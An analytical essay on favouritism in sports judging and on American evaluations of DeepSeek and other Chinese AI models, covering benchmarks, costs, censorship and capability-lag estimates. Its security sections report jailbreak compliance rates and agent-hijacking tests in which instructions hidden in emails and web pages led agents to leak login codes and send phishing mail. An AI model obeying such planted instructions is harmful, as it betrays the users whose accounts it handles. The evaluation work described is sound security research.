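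Now suppose the judge who would have given 85 adds 3 points for a compatriot and gives 88. The highest and lowest marks are still 90 and 80, so trimming does not remove the 88, which counts as one of seven marks rather than one of nine. The extra 3 points raise the trimmed average by 0.43 (3 ÷ 7) but the plain average by only 0.33 (3 ÷ 9).

If the same judge adds 10 points, trimming removes the resulting 95 as the highest mark but keeps the 90 it would otherwise have removed, so the trimmed average still rises by 0.71. The table also shows what happens when three judges, whose honest marks would have been 84, 85 and 86, all add points.

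| | Plain average | Trimmed average |
|---|---|---|
| No bias | 85.00 | 85.00 |
| One judge adds 3 | 85.33 | 85.43 |
| One judge adds 10 | 86.11 | 85.71 |
| Three judges add 3 each | 86.00 | 86.29 |
| Three judges add 10 each | 88.33 | 88.43 |

On average, trimming reduces the effect of one judge's bias only when the bias is large. If the biased judge would have given the highest mark anyway, the extra points don't change the trimmed average. But averaged over all nine judges who might be the biased one, a 3-point bias raises the trimmed average by 0.33, exactly as much as it raises the plain average. With a 10-point bias, trimming removes about two fifths of the effect.

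A three-point bias is large for this panel, about equal to the typical disagreement between judges and twice the top of Braeunig's range. Liu and Shen similarly conclude that trimming removes only a small part of a typical bias on real nine-judge skating panels. Skating officials also trim the marks for each jump, spin and other element separately, so a judge who is slightly generous on every element will seldom give the most extreme mark.

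Zitzewitz argued in 2006 that both ski jumping and figure skating trimmed too many scores. Trimming discards honest scores, and it may make vote trading easier. In the table's three-judge rows, a small group of allies keeps nearly all of its extra points despite the trimming. The same arithmetic would apply to a panel of AI testers that averaged its scores this way.

Trimming could still help if it changed how judges behave. In theory, a judge who wants to help a compatriot still has reason to give the highest mark, because even if that mark is dropped, another judge's high mark stays in. But judges who care about their reputation may not want the published results to show that their marks were dropped.

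Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski (*Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism*, 2026) tested this using a rule change in freeski halfpipe, where skiers perform tricks in a large snow channel. Until 2018, five judges scored each run out of 100, and the result was the average of their scores. From the 2018/19 season, there were usually six judges, and the highest and lowest scores no longer counted. They compared 29,383 scores from before and after the change.

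Before the change, judges scored compatriots 0.37 points higher than the other judges did for the same run. Afterwards the difference was 0.13 points, which was no longer statistically significant. The judge from the athlete's own country also gave the highest score on the panel less often. With five judges, this would happen 20 percent of the time by chance, but it happened 28 percent of the time. With six judges, the rate expected by chance was 16.7 percent, and the actual rate was 19.4 percent for men and 21.2 percent for women.

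Krumer and colleagues conclude that trimming made judges more sincere. They may be right, but the evidence is weaker than it sounds, because bias can be significant before a reform and insignificant after it without having fallen significantly. The estimated fall is 0.24 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a fall of about 0.57 to a rise of about 0.09. Bias dropped sharply in men's finals, from 0.64 points to 0.11, but stayed at about 0.47 in women's finals.

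Other things changed around the same time. Adding a sixth judge could by itself reduce the measured bias by up to 20 percent. From about 2019/20, the head judge received an automatic alert when scores were unusually far apart, which might have restrained biased judges even without trimming. Only 12 of the 55 judges in the study worked in both periods. One can conclude only that bias probably fell and that trimming may be part of the reason.

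### Hiding the judges' names, and restoring them

After the Salt Lake City scandal, the International Skating Union (ISU), which governs figure skating, stopped revealing which judge had given which mark. The ISU compared this to a secret ballot. A judge who has promised to support another country's skater can break the promise without being caught, so deals can't be enforced. But anonymity also stops journalists, fans and researchers from checking how each judge marked.

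Zitzewitz reports that the ISU went further and altered online score sheets from past competitions to hide which judge had given each mark and which country each judge represented. It also started discarding the marks of three of the twelve judges, chosen at random. This didn't remove bias, because a biased judge was as likely to be kept as any other, and it added luck to the results. When the statistician Jay Emerson noticed that the random choice had decided a medal, the ISU apparently responded by scrambling the order of the marks on its score sheets.

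Anonymity made bias harder to measure, but the public still knew who sat on each panel, so Zitzewitz could compare skaters' results with and without a compatriot among the judges. The difference is the total advantage, from both the compatriot's generous scoring and any help from other judges. He concluded that bias grew by about 20 percent after the ISU introduced anonymity, and that transparency works better than anonymity.

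Whether bias rose depends on the unit of measurement. Braeunig's review reports the same advantage as a share of normal disagreement between judges, which fell from 17.8 percent under the old scoring system to 13.7 percent under the new one. The two findings can both be true if judges disagreed more under the new system, since the same bias would then be a smaller share of the disagreement.

The ISU also introduced a more objective scoring system and, for a time, larger panels. Either change might have reduced bias and so hidden some of the harm from anonymity, or the new scoring system might have changed the bias in some other way. Liu and Shen also object to comparisons between panels on technical grounds. At some competitions almost every skater has a compatriot among the judges, and a standard regression can then give some comparisons a negative weight, so a real advantage at one event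 lowers the overall estimate. They find that the problem nearly disappears when they use only competitions with randomly drawn panels.

All this makes the 20 percent a rough figure. It's still fair to say no one has shown that secrecy reduced favouritism, which was the main argument for it.

After the 2015/16 season, the ISU resumed disclosing which judge gave each mark. No study cited here compares the seasons just before and after this change, and Liu and Shen's data begin in 2016/17. Their data show that a strong bias towards compatriots has persisted through a decade of disclosure. Disclosure did let outsiders study individual judges again. After the 2018 Olympics, the ISU suspended two Chinese judges whom it suspected of favouring Chinese skaters. Dumoulin and Mercier cite this case in *Accuracy and National Bias of Figure Skating Judges* as a reason for systematic monitoring.

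Publishing judges' names may also affect whether trimming works. Freeski judges could see their scores crossed out next to their names in the official results. If embarrassment is what restrained them, trimming an anonymous panel's scores wouldn't have the same effect.

### Who appoints the judges

Ski jumping's international federation chose the sport's Olympic judges, while in figure skating the national federations chose them. Zitzewitz found that more biased judges were less likely to be chosen for the Olympics in ski jumping, but more likely in figure skating.

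This gives ambitious judges in the two sports opposite incentives. A ski jumping judge who hopes to reach the Olympics has reason to be fair at smaller events, and these judges were less biased there. A figure skating judge has to please a national federation, and skating judges were more biased at smaller events. Zitzewitz suggests pressure from their federations may make them more biased than they want to be. Katarina Witt, a former Olympic champion from East Germany, said judges in state-run sports systems were told to be biased and had no choice.

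The explanation is persuasive, but it rests on a comparison of only two sports. Figure skating is also more subjective and has a different culture, and either difference could affect how judges behave. Central appointment doesn't guarantee fairness, because the international ski federation also appoints freeski judges, and they favoured their compatriots before the rule change.

For individual figure skating events at the Olympics and world championships, officials now draw thirteen national federations at random, and each nominates a judge. Because the federations still choose the judges, the incentive that Zitzewitz described remains. At Grand Prix events, the host invites the judges.

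A sport can also keep compatriots off the panel. Gymnastics tries to do this in finals, and Liu and Shen recommend that skating exclude judges from the federations of its leading skaters when feasible. This removes a judge's direct interest in a compatriot, but it doesn't prevent deals with judges from other countries. It may also exclude experienced judges from the countries where the sport is strongest. Enlarging the panel, by contrast, makes it more likely that an athlete has a compatriot on it.

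Evidence from cricket suggests that working alongside a neutral colleague can reduce a judge's national bias. In international matches, two umpires on the field make separate decisions in each other's presence. Fernando and George studied several reforms of this system in *Out of Sight, Out of Mind?* and found that umpires from the home country were less biased when their colleague came from neither team's country. Evaluation by people they couldn't see did not reduce their bias. The improvement was temporary, and Fernando and George attribute it to social pressure.

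### The ice dance final of 2026

At the 2026 Winter Olympics in Milan, the French ice dancers Laurence Fournier Beaudry and Guillaume Cizeron won gold ahead of the Americans Madison Chock and Evan Bates. Many fans accused the French judge of favouring the French couple. The International Skating Union (ISU) replied that it was normal for judges to give a range of scores, according to BroBible's *Data Shows Clear Bias In Figure Skating Scoring At Winter Olympics*.

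The dispute is poor evidence of bias. It concerns one judge at one event, and people examined the marks because the result was controversial. Judges in the sport favour compatriots on average, so a French judge preferring a French couple is unsurprising, but the couple may also have deserved the preference. Liu and Shen decline to rank individual judges, partly because the estimates are unstable for anyone who has judged few events.

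Liu and Shen estimated how much the Olympic results depended on which judges were drawn. They repeatedly drew new panels under the official rules and recalculated the scores, allowing for the biases they had measured. The winner changed in 45 to 57 percent of the draws in ice dance and in 20 to 27 percent in the women's event. Fair judges with different opinions would also produce different winners in a very close contest, so the ice dance figure doesn't measure how often bias decided the title. The ranges also depend on how Liu and Shen model that honest disagreement.

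The draw also makes it hard for skaters to avoid being judged by a compatriot. Nine of the thirteen federations judge the first programme. The other four judge the second, along with five drawn from the original nine. A skater whose federation is among the thirteen therefore has a compatriot judging at least one of the two programmes, and a 5 in 13 chance of having one judge both.

A separate technical panel identifies each jump, spin or lift and sets its difficulty, and Liu and Shen found that its members also favour compatriots. The panel's decisions determine the base value in every judge's score, so dropping the highest and lowest marks doesn't remove this bias.

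## The first American evaluation of DeepSeek, September 2025

CAISI published its first big comparison of Chinese and American models on 30 September 2025. In figure skating, researchers can look for favouritism by comparing the marks of the nine judges on a panel. CAISI was the only judge in this comparison, so its scores alone can't show whether it favoured the American side. But readers can examine the choices behind each score and compare the results with other people's tests of DeepSeek.

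### What CAISI tested

CAISI tested three DeepSeek models: R1, its May 2025 update R1-0528, and V3.1, the newest. It compared them with four American models: Anthropic's Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, and gpt-oss. Of the American models, only gpt-oss is open-weight, as the DeepSeek models are.

Thirteen of the 19 benchmarks measured performance. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* (2025) lists several public ones, including SWE-bench Verified, in which models repair real software; GPQA, a set of hard science questions; and three mathematics contests. NIST says CAISI also built private benchmarks with academic institutions and other federal agencies. CAISI wrote its own test of political censorship because no standard one existed.

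*DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reported that CAISI ran both the DeepSeek and the American models from downloaded weights. Among the American models, this can be true only of gpt-oss, since OpenAI and Anthropic don't release the weights of the other three. CAISI presumably used the companies' own services for those, which makes little difference to a maths score but could greatly affect a safety test.

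Eric Hartford wrote the fullest critique, *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, which called the report "a political hit piece disguised as science". Hartford makes "uncensored" open models and so has a stake in their reputation. The essay's main complaints are that CAISI left out other open models, used secret benchmarks, didn't test American models for American bias, and blurred the difference between DeepSeek's app and its downloadable weights. Some of these complaints are much stronger than others.

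### Performance and the choice of rivals

With a later evaluation of a Moonshot AI model, CAISI published scores for most of the same models on eight benchmarks. They show the percentage of tasks that each model solved:

| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 | DeepSeek R1-0528 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (cyber) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 | 36.0 |
| Cybench (cyber) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 35.5 |
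| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 | 44.6 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 |
| MMMLU (knowledge, many languages) | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 82.2 | 81.9 |
| GPQA (science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 | 81.3 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 86.2 | 87.6 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 | 73.3 |

GPT-5 beat V3.1 on all eight benchmarks, by less than one point on MMLU-Pro and by 33.5 points on Cybench. Hartford wrote that DeepSeek's models perform "slightly worse on certain benchmarks", which is fair for the knowledge tests but not for the cyber ones.

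The other American models did less well. V3.1 beat Opus 4 narrowly on GPQA and clearly in both mathematics contests. It beat gpt-oss on everything except cybersecurity. Anyone choosing an open-weight model could conclude from CAISI's own numbers that DeepSeek's was better for most purposes.

*Beyond DeepSeek*, by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues at Stanford (2025), examines Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard on which users vote for the better of two answers. In December 2025, 22 open models from five Chinese laboratories ranked above gpt-oss, the highest-ranked American open model. The paper warns that developers can game the leaderboard, but the rankings agree with CAISI's results on this point.

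NIST's announcement doesn't draw attention to any of this, because it compares V3.1 with "the best U.S. model", which it reports solved over 20 percent more software and cyber tasks. That figure appears to be a relative difference rather than a gap in percentage points. On SWE-bench Verified, Opus 4 solved 66.7 percent of tasks and V3.1 solved 54.8 percent, so Opus 4 was 12 percentage points ahead and solved 22 percent more tasks. On Cybench, GPT-5 solved 84 percent more tasks than V3.1.

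Picking the best of four American models is a reasonable way to compare each country's strongest model, but a poor way to judge American models in general. CAISI also tested models from only one Chinese company, leaving out Alibaba and Moonshot. The omission probably didn't change the conclusion about the frontier, since CAISI found the Moonshot model released that November only modestly better than V3.1.

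Hartford's complaint about secret benchmarks has some merit, because outsiders can't check results on questions they can't see. But keeping questions private also prevents developers from training models on them. GPT-5 also leads on public tests such as GPQA and SWE-bench Verified, so its lead doesn't depend on the secret benchmarks.

CAISI's evaluation put DeepSeek ahead of Opus 4 in mathematics, a result that an evaluator determined to favor American models would probably not have reported. A subtler bias is still possible. For example, CAISI's software setup might have suited American models better and lowered DeepSeek's score by a few points on every agent task. CAISI found that developers' own scores were sometimes higher than the ones it measured, particularly in software engineering, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost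 Concerns*. Meinhardt and colleagues note that this affected many leading models to varying degrees. A consistently larger gap for Chinese models would be a reason to suspect the setup, although it could also mean that Chinese companies exaggerate their scores more.

### The cost comparison

NIST announced that one American model cost 35 percent less on average than V3.1 and performed similarly on the 13 performance benchmarks. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified the American model as GPT-5-mini. Hartford complained that CAISI gave no methodology for its cost claim. But Daily Security Review reports that CAISI paired the two models because they performed about equally well, and that it explained this choice and acknowledged its limits.

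CAISI measured the cost of finishing a task rather than the price per token, the unit of text that companies charge for. Cost per task is more useful because a model with a low price per token can still be expensive if it uses many tokens. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* found that open models, including DeepSeek's, generally used more tokens than closed ones for similar tasks.

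The result also depended heavily on DeepSeek's prices at the time. According to an article carried by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, CAISI used the prices developers pay to use each model over the internet. DeepSeek had just cut those prices by more than half with its newest models, which performed no worse. If a job cost $100 on V3.1, and therefore $65 on GPT-5-mini, then at half the price and with the same number of tokens DeepSeek would charge $50, 23 percent less than GPT-5-mini. Companies can also run DeepSeek's weights on their own computers, where its prices don't apply.

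CAISI couldn't have included a price cut that came as it was publishing. Its method also hasn't always favoured American models, since CAISI later found DeepSeek's V4 cheaper than the American GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks.

### Jailbreaks

The largest differences were in security. A jailbreak is a way of wording a request so that a model complies with something it was trained to refuse. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American reference models. NIST described R1-0528 as DeepSeek's most secure model, so CAISI did not select DeepSeek's least secure model for the comparison.

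Some of the gap between 94 and 8 percent might come from filters, though, which are separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers. A company can add them when it runs its model on its own servers. Testing GPT-5 through OpenAI's service could therefore measure the model and its filters together, while testing downloaded DeepSeek weights measures only the model.

Whether this makes the comparison unfair depends on what the reader wants to know. A business choosing between OpenAI's service and its own copy of DeepSeek needs to know that the copy comes without filters. Someone who wants to know which company trained its model more carefully needs both models tested the same way. Even a careful developer has limited control once it releases the weights. CAISI (2026) acknowledged in a later assessment of a Zhipu model that people who host an open-weight model themselves can get around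 its safeguards, however robust.

Hartford argues that open models in general have weak safeguards and that CAISI should have included Llama, Mistral and Falcon. A comparison with gpt-oss, which is both American and open-weight, could already have tested the first claim, but NIST's announcement combines the American models into a single average of 8 percent. If gpt-oss was among them, openness can't explain much of the gap, because a model that complied with most requests would probably have pushed the average higher. Hartford calls gpt-oss "hilariously easy to jailbreak" but gives no figures.

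*SoK*, a genre of academic survey, supplies an outside comparison in *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (2025). It covers DeepSeek models of several sizes but older American ones, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so it doesn't replicate CAISI's test. The success rates depended heavily on the attack:

| | DeepSeek models | GPT-4 models | GPT-3.5 models |
|---|---|---|---|
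| ZeroShot attack | 33–40% | 12.7–18.9% | 24.4–28.7% |
| TAP-T attack | 36.9–52.8% | 57.7% (GPT-4 Turbo) | 63.0% (highest version) |

DeepSeek was two or three times as vulnerable as GPT-4 to the first attack, a much smaller difference than the twelvefold one CAISI found. It resisted the second attack better than GPT-4 Turbo did, but GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo were still the most robust overall. The study therefore supports CAISI's ranking but not the size of its gap. CAISI's larger gap could reflect better defences in newer American models, its choice of jailbreak, or both.

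Choosing a well-known jailbreak probably widened the gap. A company that hosts its own model can block a known attack the day it learns of it, whereas downloaded weights stay as they are. But DeepSeek doesn't seem to have fixed known attacks in new models either. *Security Stress Test*, published by the research group FAR.AI, found that a jailbreak shared on social media for V3.2 worked unchanged on the later V4-Pro. This finding, from a tester outside government, is evidence of a real weakness in DeepSeek's models.

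### Agent hijacking

An attacker can try to hijack an AI agent by hiding instructions in the emails and web pages it reads while it works. CAISI found that agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as those based on American frontier models to follow such instructions.

The underlying rates are more informative than the ratio. R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37 percent of tests, compared with 4 percent for the American models, according to Ticong. That is about nine times as often. V3.1 sent phishing emails in 48 percent of hijacking attempts and the leading American model sent none, so no ratio can be calculated. Both differences are large enough to matter to someone deciding whether to give an agent access to their email.

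CAISI disclosed a good deal about this kind of test. In an account of its hijacking research, CAISI says it used AgentDojo, a public set of simulated tasks, along with its own scenarios and new attacks it developed with UK AISI. Other researchers can at least repeat the AgentDojo part.

American companies may have been better prepared for the test, however. A later paper on hijacking (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) includes authors from CAISI, the British institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, but none from a Chinese developer. Companies that work with a tester can learn which attacks it uses and train their models to resist them. This training would make the models safer against those attacks, but the test would then overstate their resistance to unfamiliar ones. The paper doesn't show that this happened in 2025.

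Hartford's strongest point about security is that DeepSeek's app sends data to servers in China, but running its weights locally doesn't. CAISI's download figures therefore don't measure how much data reaches China. Hartford also stresses that CAISI found no backdoors or spyware, and suggests that sceptics run the model while watching their network traffic. That test wouldn't detect the problem CAISI measured, which was agent hijacking. A hijacked agent with access to email can send out passwords even if its developer put nothing malicious in the weights.

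### Who decides which political narratives are false

CAISI also asked the models 190 open-ended questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations. It later explained that each model's score was the average percentage of Chinese Communist Party talking points that its answers agreed with. NIST announced that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" party narratives as the American models did.

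Ticong reports that V3.1 scored 5 percent in English and 12 percent in Chinese, compared with 2 to 3 percent for the American models. V3.1 was therefore about twice as likely as the American models to repeat the narratives in English and four to six times as likely in Chinese. "Four times" is a fair summary across languages, but an American company using the model only in English would see a difference of two or three percentage points.

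People working for or with the US government decided which narratives were inaccurate. In July 2025 a Reuters story, carried by The Standard as *US scrutinizes Chinese AI for ideological bias, memo shows*, described a memo on a similar exercise at the State and Commerce Departments. Officials asked models standard questions in English and Chinese, then scored whether the models engaged with the questions and how closely their answers followed Beijing's line. One State Department official said the government might publish the results to raise the alarm. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, but the memo doesn't establish that the same officials wrote CAISI's questions.

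The choice of standard matters more for the status of Taiwan, which governments dispute, than for whether soldiers killed protesters in Beijing in 1989, which has a factual answer. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) gave R1 zero out of ten on a Taiwan benchmark in both English and Chinese, and all six Chinese models failed. A model could fail by stating Beijing's position that Taiwan is part of China, so the benchmark partly measures agreement with one side. Some prompts, including "Is Taiwan a country?", produced only a server error, which is censorship whichever side is right.

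Hartford rightly objects that CAISI didn't run an equivalent test of American narratives. American models might repeat the US government's talking points as often as DeepSeek repeats the Chinese government's, and CAISI's test couldn't detect it.

*Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a more balanced experiment, with 100 questions on topics sensitive in China and 100 on topics sensitive in the United States. It measured how far each model's answers departed from those of a group of baseline models. R1 stood out on the Chinese topics, but no model stood out on the American ones. This suggests that R1's unusual behaviour is specific to China and doesn't extend to political topics in general. But most of the baseline models were Western. If they all shared an American slant, it would be part of the baseline and wouldn't count as a departure.

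American models also avoid some political subjects. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) found that both R1 and Meta's Llama 3.1 refused politically sensitive requests that had negligible malicious intent. But refusing to answer isn't the same as repeating propaganda, so this finding doesn't make the two models equivalent in CAISI's test.

How a model is hosted can also change the result. In the experiment with Chinese and American topics, a version of R1 hosted by Amazon's cloud service didn't give the unusual answers on China. An evaluator who tests only one version can't assume every customer will get the same political answers.

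Many other testers have found Chinese censorship in DeepSeek's models. *R1dacted* (2025) presents 10,030 prompts that R1 censored and reports that DeepSeek's V3 censored them much less often. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) cites data from the non-profit SpeechMap showing that R1-0528 was the most tightly controlled DeepSeek model up to that time. CAISI later called R1-0528 the most censored Chinese model it had tested.

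Government bodies in smaller countries reported the same problem. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service (2026) found DeepSeek fairly neutral about Estonia's independence in 1991 but increasingly evasive and ideological about recent events. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* reported that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the state's guidance. Neither country has an AI industry that rivals America's, but both are American allies, and their agencies have their own reasons to be wary of China.

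The size of the effect varies with the subject and language. StopFake, a Ukrainian fact-checking site, describes an audit of six models that used seven questions about the war in Ukraine. DeepSeek was largely accurate in English and Ukrainian, but several of its Russian answers endorsed Kremlin talking points. Seven questions are too few to measure the effect reliably, but the results suggest that a model's accuracy can depend on the language of the question.

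### From the measurements to the announcement

NIST was less careful in its press release than in its measurements. It opened the release by saying that DeepSeek lagged behind American models in performance, cost, security and adoption, but it based the claim about cost on one pair of models.

The evidence on adoption was mixed. Downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000 percent since January, according to the same press release. V3.1 received 97.5 million queries in its first four weeks on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. Ticong reports that this was about 25 percent more than gpt-oss, the American open-weight model, received in its first month. But figures that CAISI published in December imply that people downloaded gpt-oss more than twice as often as R1 in the month after each came out.

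Lutnick went further, saying in the press release that "American AI dominates". On X he wrote that DeepSeek lagged "especially in cyber and software engineering", which is closer to the results. Both statements drew a conclusion about "foreign AI" from tests of one company's models, and CAISI hadn't tested any models from Europe or elsewhere in Asia. A low score in software engineering also doesn't make a model dangerous, and the hijacking results were better evidence of danger.

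CAISI cautioned that its measurements "are known to have methodological limitations", as quoted in MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags*. Such qualifications tend to disappear when others repeat the findings. Tom's Hardware wrote that American models had won every test, but NIST had claimed only "almost every benchmark". MeriTalk also reported that DeepSeek cost 35 percent more than the American model, but if the American model costs 35 percent less, DeepSeek costs 54 percent more.

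The hijacking figure has remained in use the longest. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a June 2026 report for the Center for a New American Security, states in its executive summary that DeepSeek-based agents "are 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions" than American ones. CAISI had measured that ratio in simulations with R1-0528, which was a year old by the time the report appeared.

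## American estimates of how far Chinese models trail, 2025 to 2026

CAISI's September 2025 report compared DeepSeek with American models one benchmark at a time. In 2026 the centre began to summarise such comparisons as a capability lag, the time since American developers first released a model as good as a new Chinese one. Its best-known estimate is that DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, trails by about eight months. Estimates from outside government for that spring range from about two months to ten. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in which tests people use and how they convert scores into months.

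### Three reports

In December 2025 CAISI reported on Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot AI had released the month before. CAISI called it the most capable Chinese model so far, although it scored only 4.3 percentage points higher than DeepSeek V3.1 on average across eight benchmarks. K2 Thinking solved fewer cyber and software tasks than GPT-5 or Opus 4, which were both months older, but CAISI did not estimate the lag in months. The model's answers agreed with about 26 percent of Communist Party talking points in Chinese, compared with 7 percent in English.

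K2 Thinking also scored highest of the seven models on SMT 2025, a mathematics contest, with 93.1 percent to GPT-5's 91.8. CAISI left this out of its written findings, but that matters little because the lead amounts to less than one of the contest's 58 questions.

CAISI (2026) published its results for DeepSeek V4 Pro (V4 from here on) on 1 May, a week after the model came out. The scores are percentages of tasks solved:

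| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber) | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 (estimate) |
| PortBench (software) | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | 79 | 63 | no score | 46 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| FrontierScience (science) | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
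| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |
| Overall ability score | 1260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 749 ± 46 | 800 ± 28 |

The first three benchmarks are the hardest. CAISI built CTF-Archive-Diamond from 285 difficult hacking puzzles on a university's training site. It ran V4 on only some of the puzzles and estimated the overall score from those results. In PortBench, another CAISI benchmark, models rewrite command-line tools in a different programming language, and the tasks are secret. The ARC Prize Foundation keeps the ARC-AGI-2 tasks "semi-private", meaning a few outside parties may have seen them. The other six benchmarks are public.

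CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) followed in July. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, had released the model on 16 June. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and about as capable at cyber tasks as Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. That implies a lag of six months overall and a little over four months in cyber. The next assessment, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), covered only cyber.

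### Estimating ability from test answers

CAISI doesn't simply average the percentages. It uses item response theory (IRT), a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question together. Here the students are AI models and the questions are benchmark tasks. CAISI chose the simplest version, which has one number for each model and one for each task:

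p = σ(θ − δ)

In this formula, p is the probability that the model solves the task, θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), turns the difference θ − δ into a probability. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of solving it. The chance is 73 percent if the model's ability is one unit higher than the difficulty, and 88 percent if it is two units higher.

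The odds that a model of ability θ succeeds at a task of difficulty δ, p/(1 − p), equal e^(θ − δ). If two models attempt the same task, the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in their abilities, because the task's difficulty cancels out. CAISI can therefore put models on one scale even if they didn't all take the same benchmarks. The V4 report used 16 benchmarks and 35 models. CAISI gave equal weight to each of the five fields, and to each benchmark within a field.

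The ability scores in the table use a scale like the Elo ratings of chess players, on which 400 points mean ten times the odds. Opus 4.6 scored 999 and V4 scored 800, a gap of 199 points. The odds that Opus 4.6 solves a given task are therefore 10^(199/400), or 3.1, times the odds that V4 does. In percentages:

| If V4's chance of solving a task is | Opus 4.6's chance is |
|---|---|
| 10% | 26% |
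| 50% | 76% |
| 90% | 97% |

If the errors in the two scores are independent, the gap is 199 ± 39 points, and the odds ratio is between about 2.5 and 3.9. GPT-5.5 is 460 points ahead of V4, so its odds are 14 times V4's.

The formula assumes that one number can describe a model's ability, which doesn't fit V4 well. V4 solved 97 percent of the problems in OTIS-AIME, a mathematics contest. Opus 4.6, rated 199 points higher, should have solved 99 percent but solved 92 percent. The contest has only 30 problems, so this could be luck, but Opus 4.6 also scored below V4 in the other two mathematics contests. V4 is strong at mathematics and weak at hacking, so its overall score depends on how much each counts.

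V4's overall score depends heavily on three hard tests, CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. CAISI's weights, applied to the nine benchmarks in the table, give these three half the total, because cyber and abstract reasoning have one test each. IRT adds to their influence, because a task provides the most information about a model that has an even chance of solving it. The information is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of solving the task, so a task that V4 solves 46 percent of the time is about six times as informative as one it solves 96 percent of the time. This is statistically sensible, because a test that every model passes can't be used to rank them.

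### Turning ability into months

To estimate the lag, CAISI plots the scores of each country's frontier models by release date, counting a model as frontier if it scores higher than every earlier model from its country. CAISI then fits a straight line to each country's points and compares the two. In the V4 report, the American line is roughly eight months ahead of the Chinese one. V4's own score was close to that of GPT-5, which came out eight and a half months earlier.

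The report gives margins of error for the models' scores but not for its estimate of an eight-month lag. A rough calculation shows how much an error in a score could change that estimate. GPT-5.5 came out eight and a half months after GPT-5. If GPT-5 scored about 800, as V4 did, the best American score rose by about 54 points a month between the two releases. At that rate, an error of 100 points in V4's score would change the estimated lag by almost two months.

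Changing the tests can change the estimated gap by that much. GLM-5.2 and V4 scored within about two points of each other on seven of the eight benchmarks used for both. On the eighth, CTF-Archive-Diamond, GLM-5.2 scored 39 percent and V4 an estimated 32 percent. Yet CAISI matched V4 with a model from August 2025 and GLM-5.2 with one from December. Between the two evaluations, CAISI dropped ARC-AGI-2, where V4 was 17 points behind Opus 4.6, and added ExploitBench, a public test of turning software flaws into working attacks. GLM-5.2 may well be the better model, but some of the apparent catching up could come from the change in tests.

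### The dispute over held-out tests

DeepSeek's technical report put V4 roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, while CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Both disagreements come from tests that the developer hadn't reported. The charts in CAISI's V4 report show V4 keeping up on the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose but falling behind on several that DeepSeek's report left out.

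CAISI says it committed to its set of benchmarks before it saw the results, so it couldn't have picked tests because V4 had done badly on them. It could still have chosen the kind of test on which a Chinese model was likely to do badly, because it had known since September 2025 that DeepSeek's models were weakest at cyber and software tasks. However, a government has good reason to measure these skills.

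The explanation least flattering to Chinese developers is that they train on public benchmarks, either deliberately or by failing to filter the questions out of their training data. If so, a held-out test would reveal their models' true level. The research group Epoch AI found no sign of misreported scores on GPQA when it compared developers' figures with its own runs of eight models released between 2023 and 2025. DeepSeek's figure for R1 was 0.2 points lower than Epoch AI's and Alibaba's for Qwen 3 was 0.4 points higher, while five American developers' figures were 0.5 to 2.8 points higher. None of the differences was statistically significant. However, this comparison can't detect whether a model saw the questions in training, because its score would be equally inflated whoever ran the test.

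Better evidence comes from *How far behind are open models* (2026), by the people who run WeirdML, a private benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks. They collected results from 17 benchmarks, eight private and nine public. For each benchmark, they set several threshold scores and measured how long after the first closed model an open-weight model reached each one. In spring 2026, the lag was eight to ten months on the private benchmarks and four to six on the public ones. Counting only Chinese open-weight models made almost no difference.

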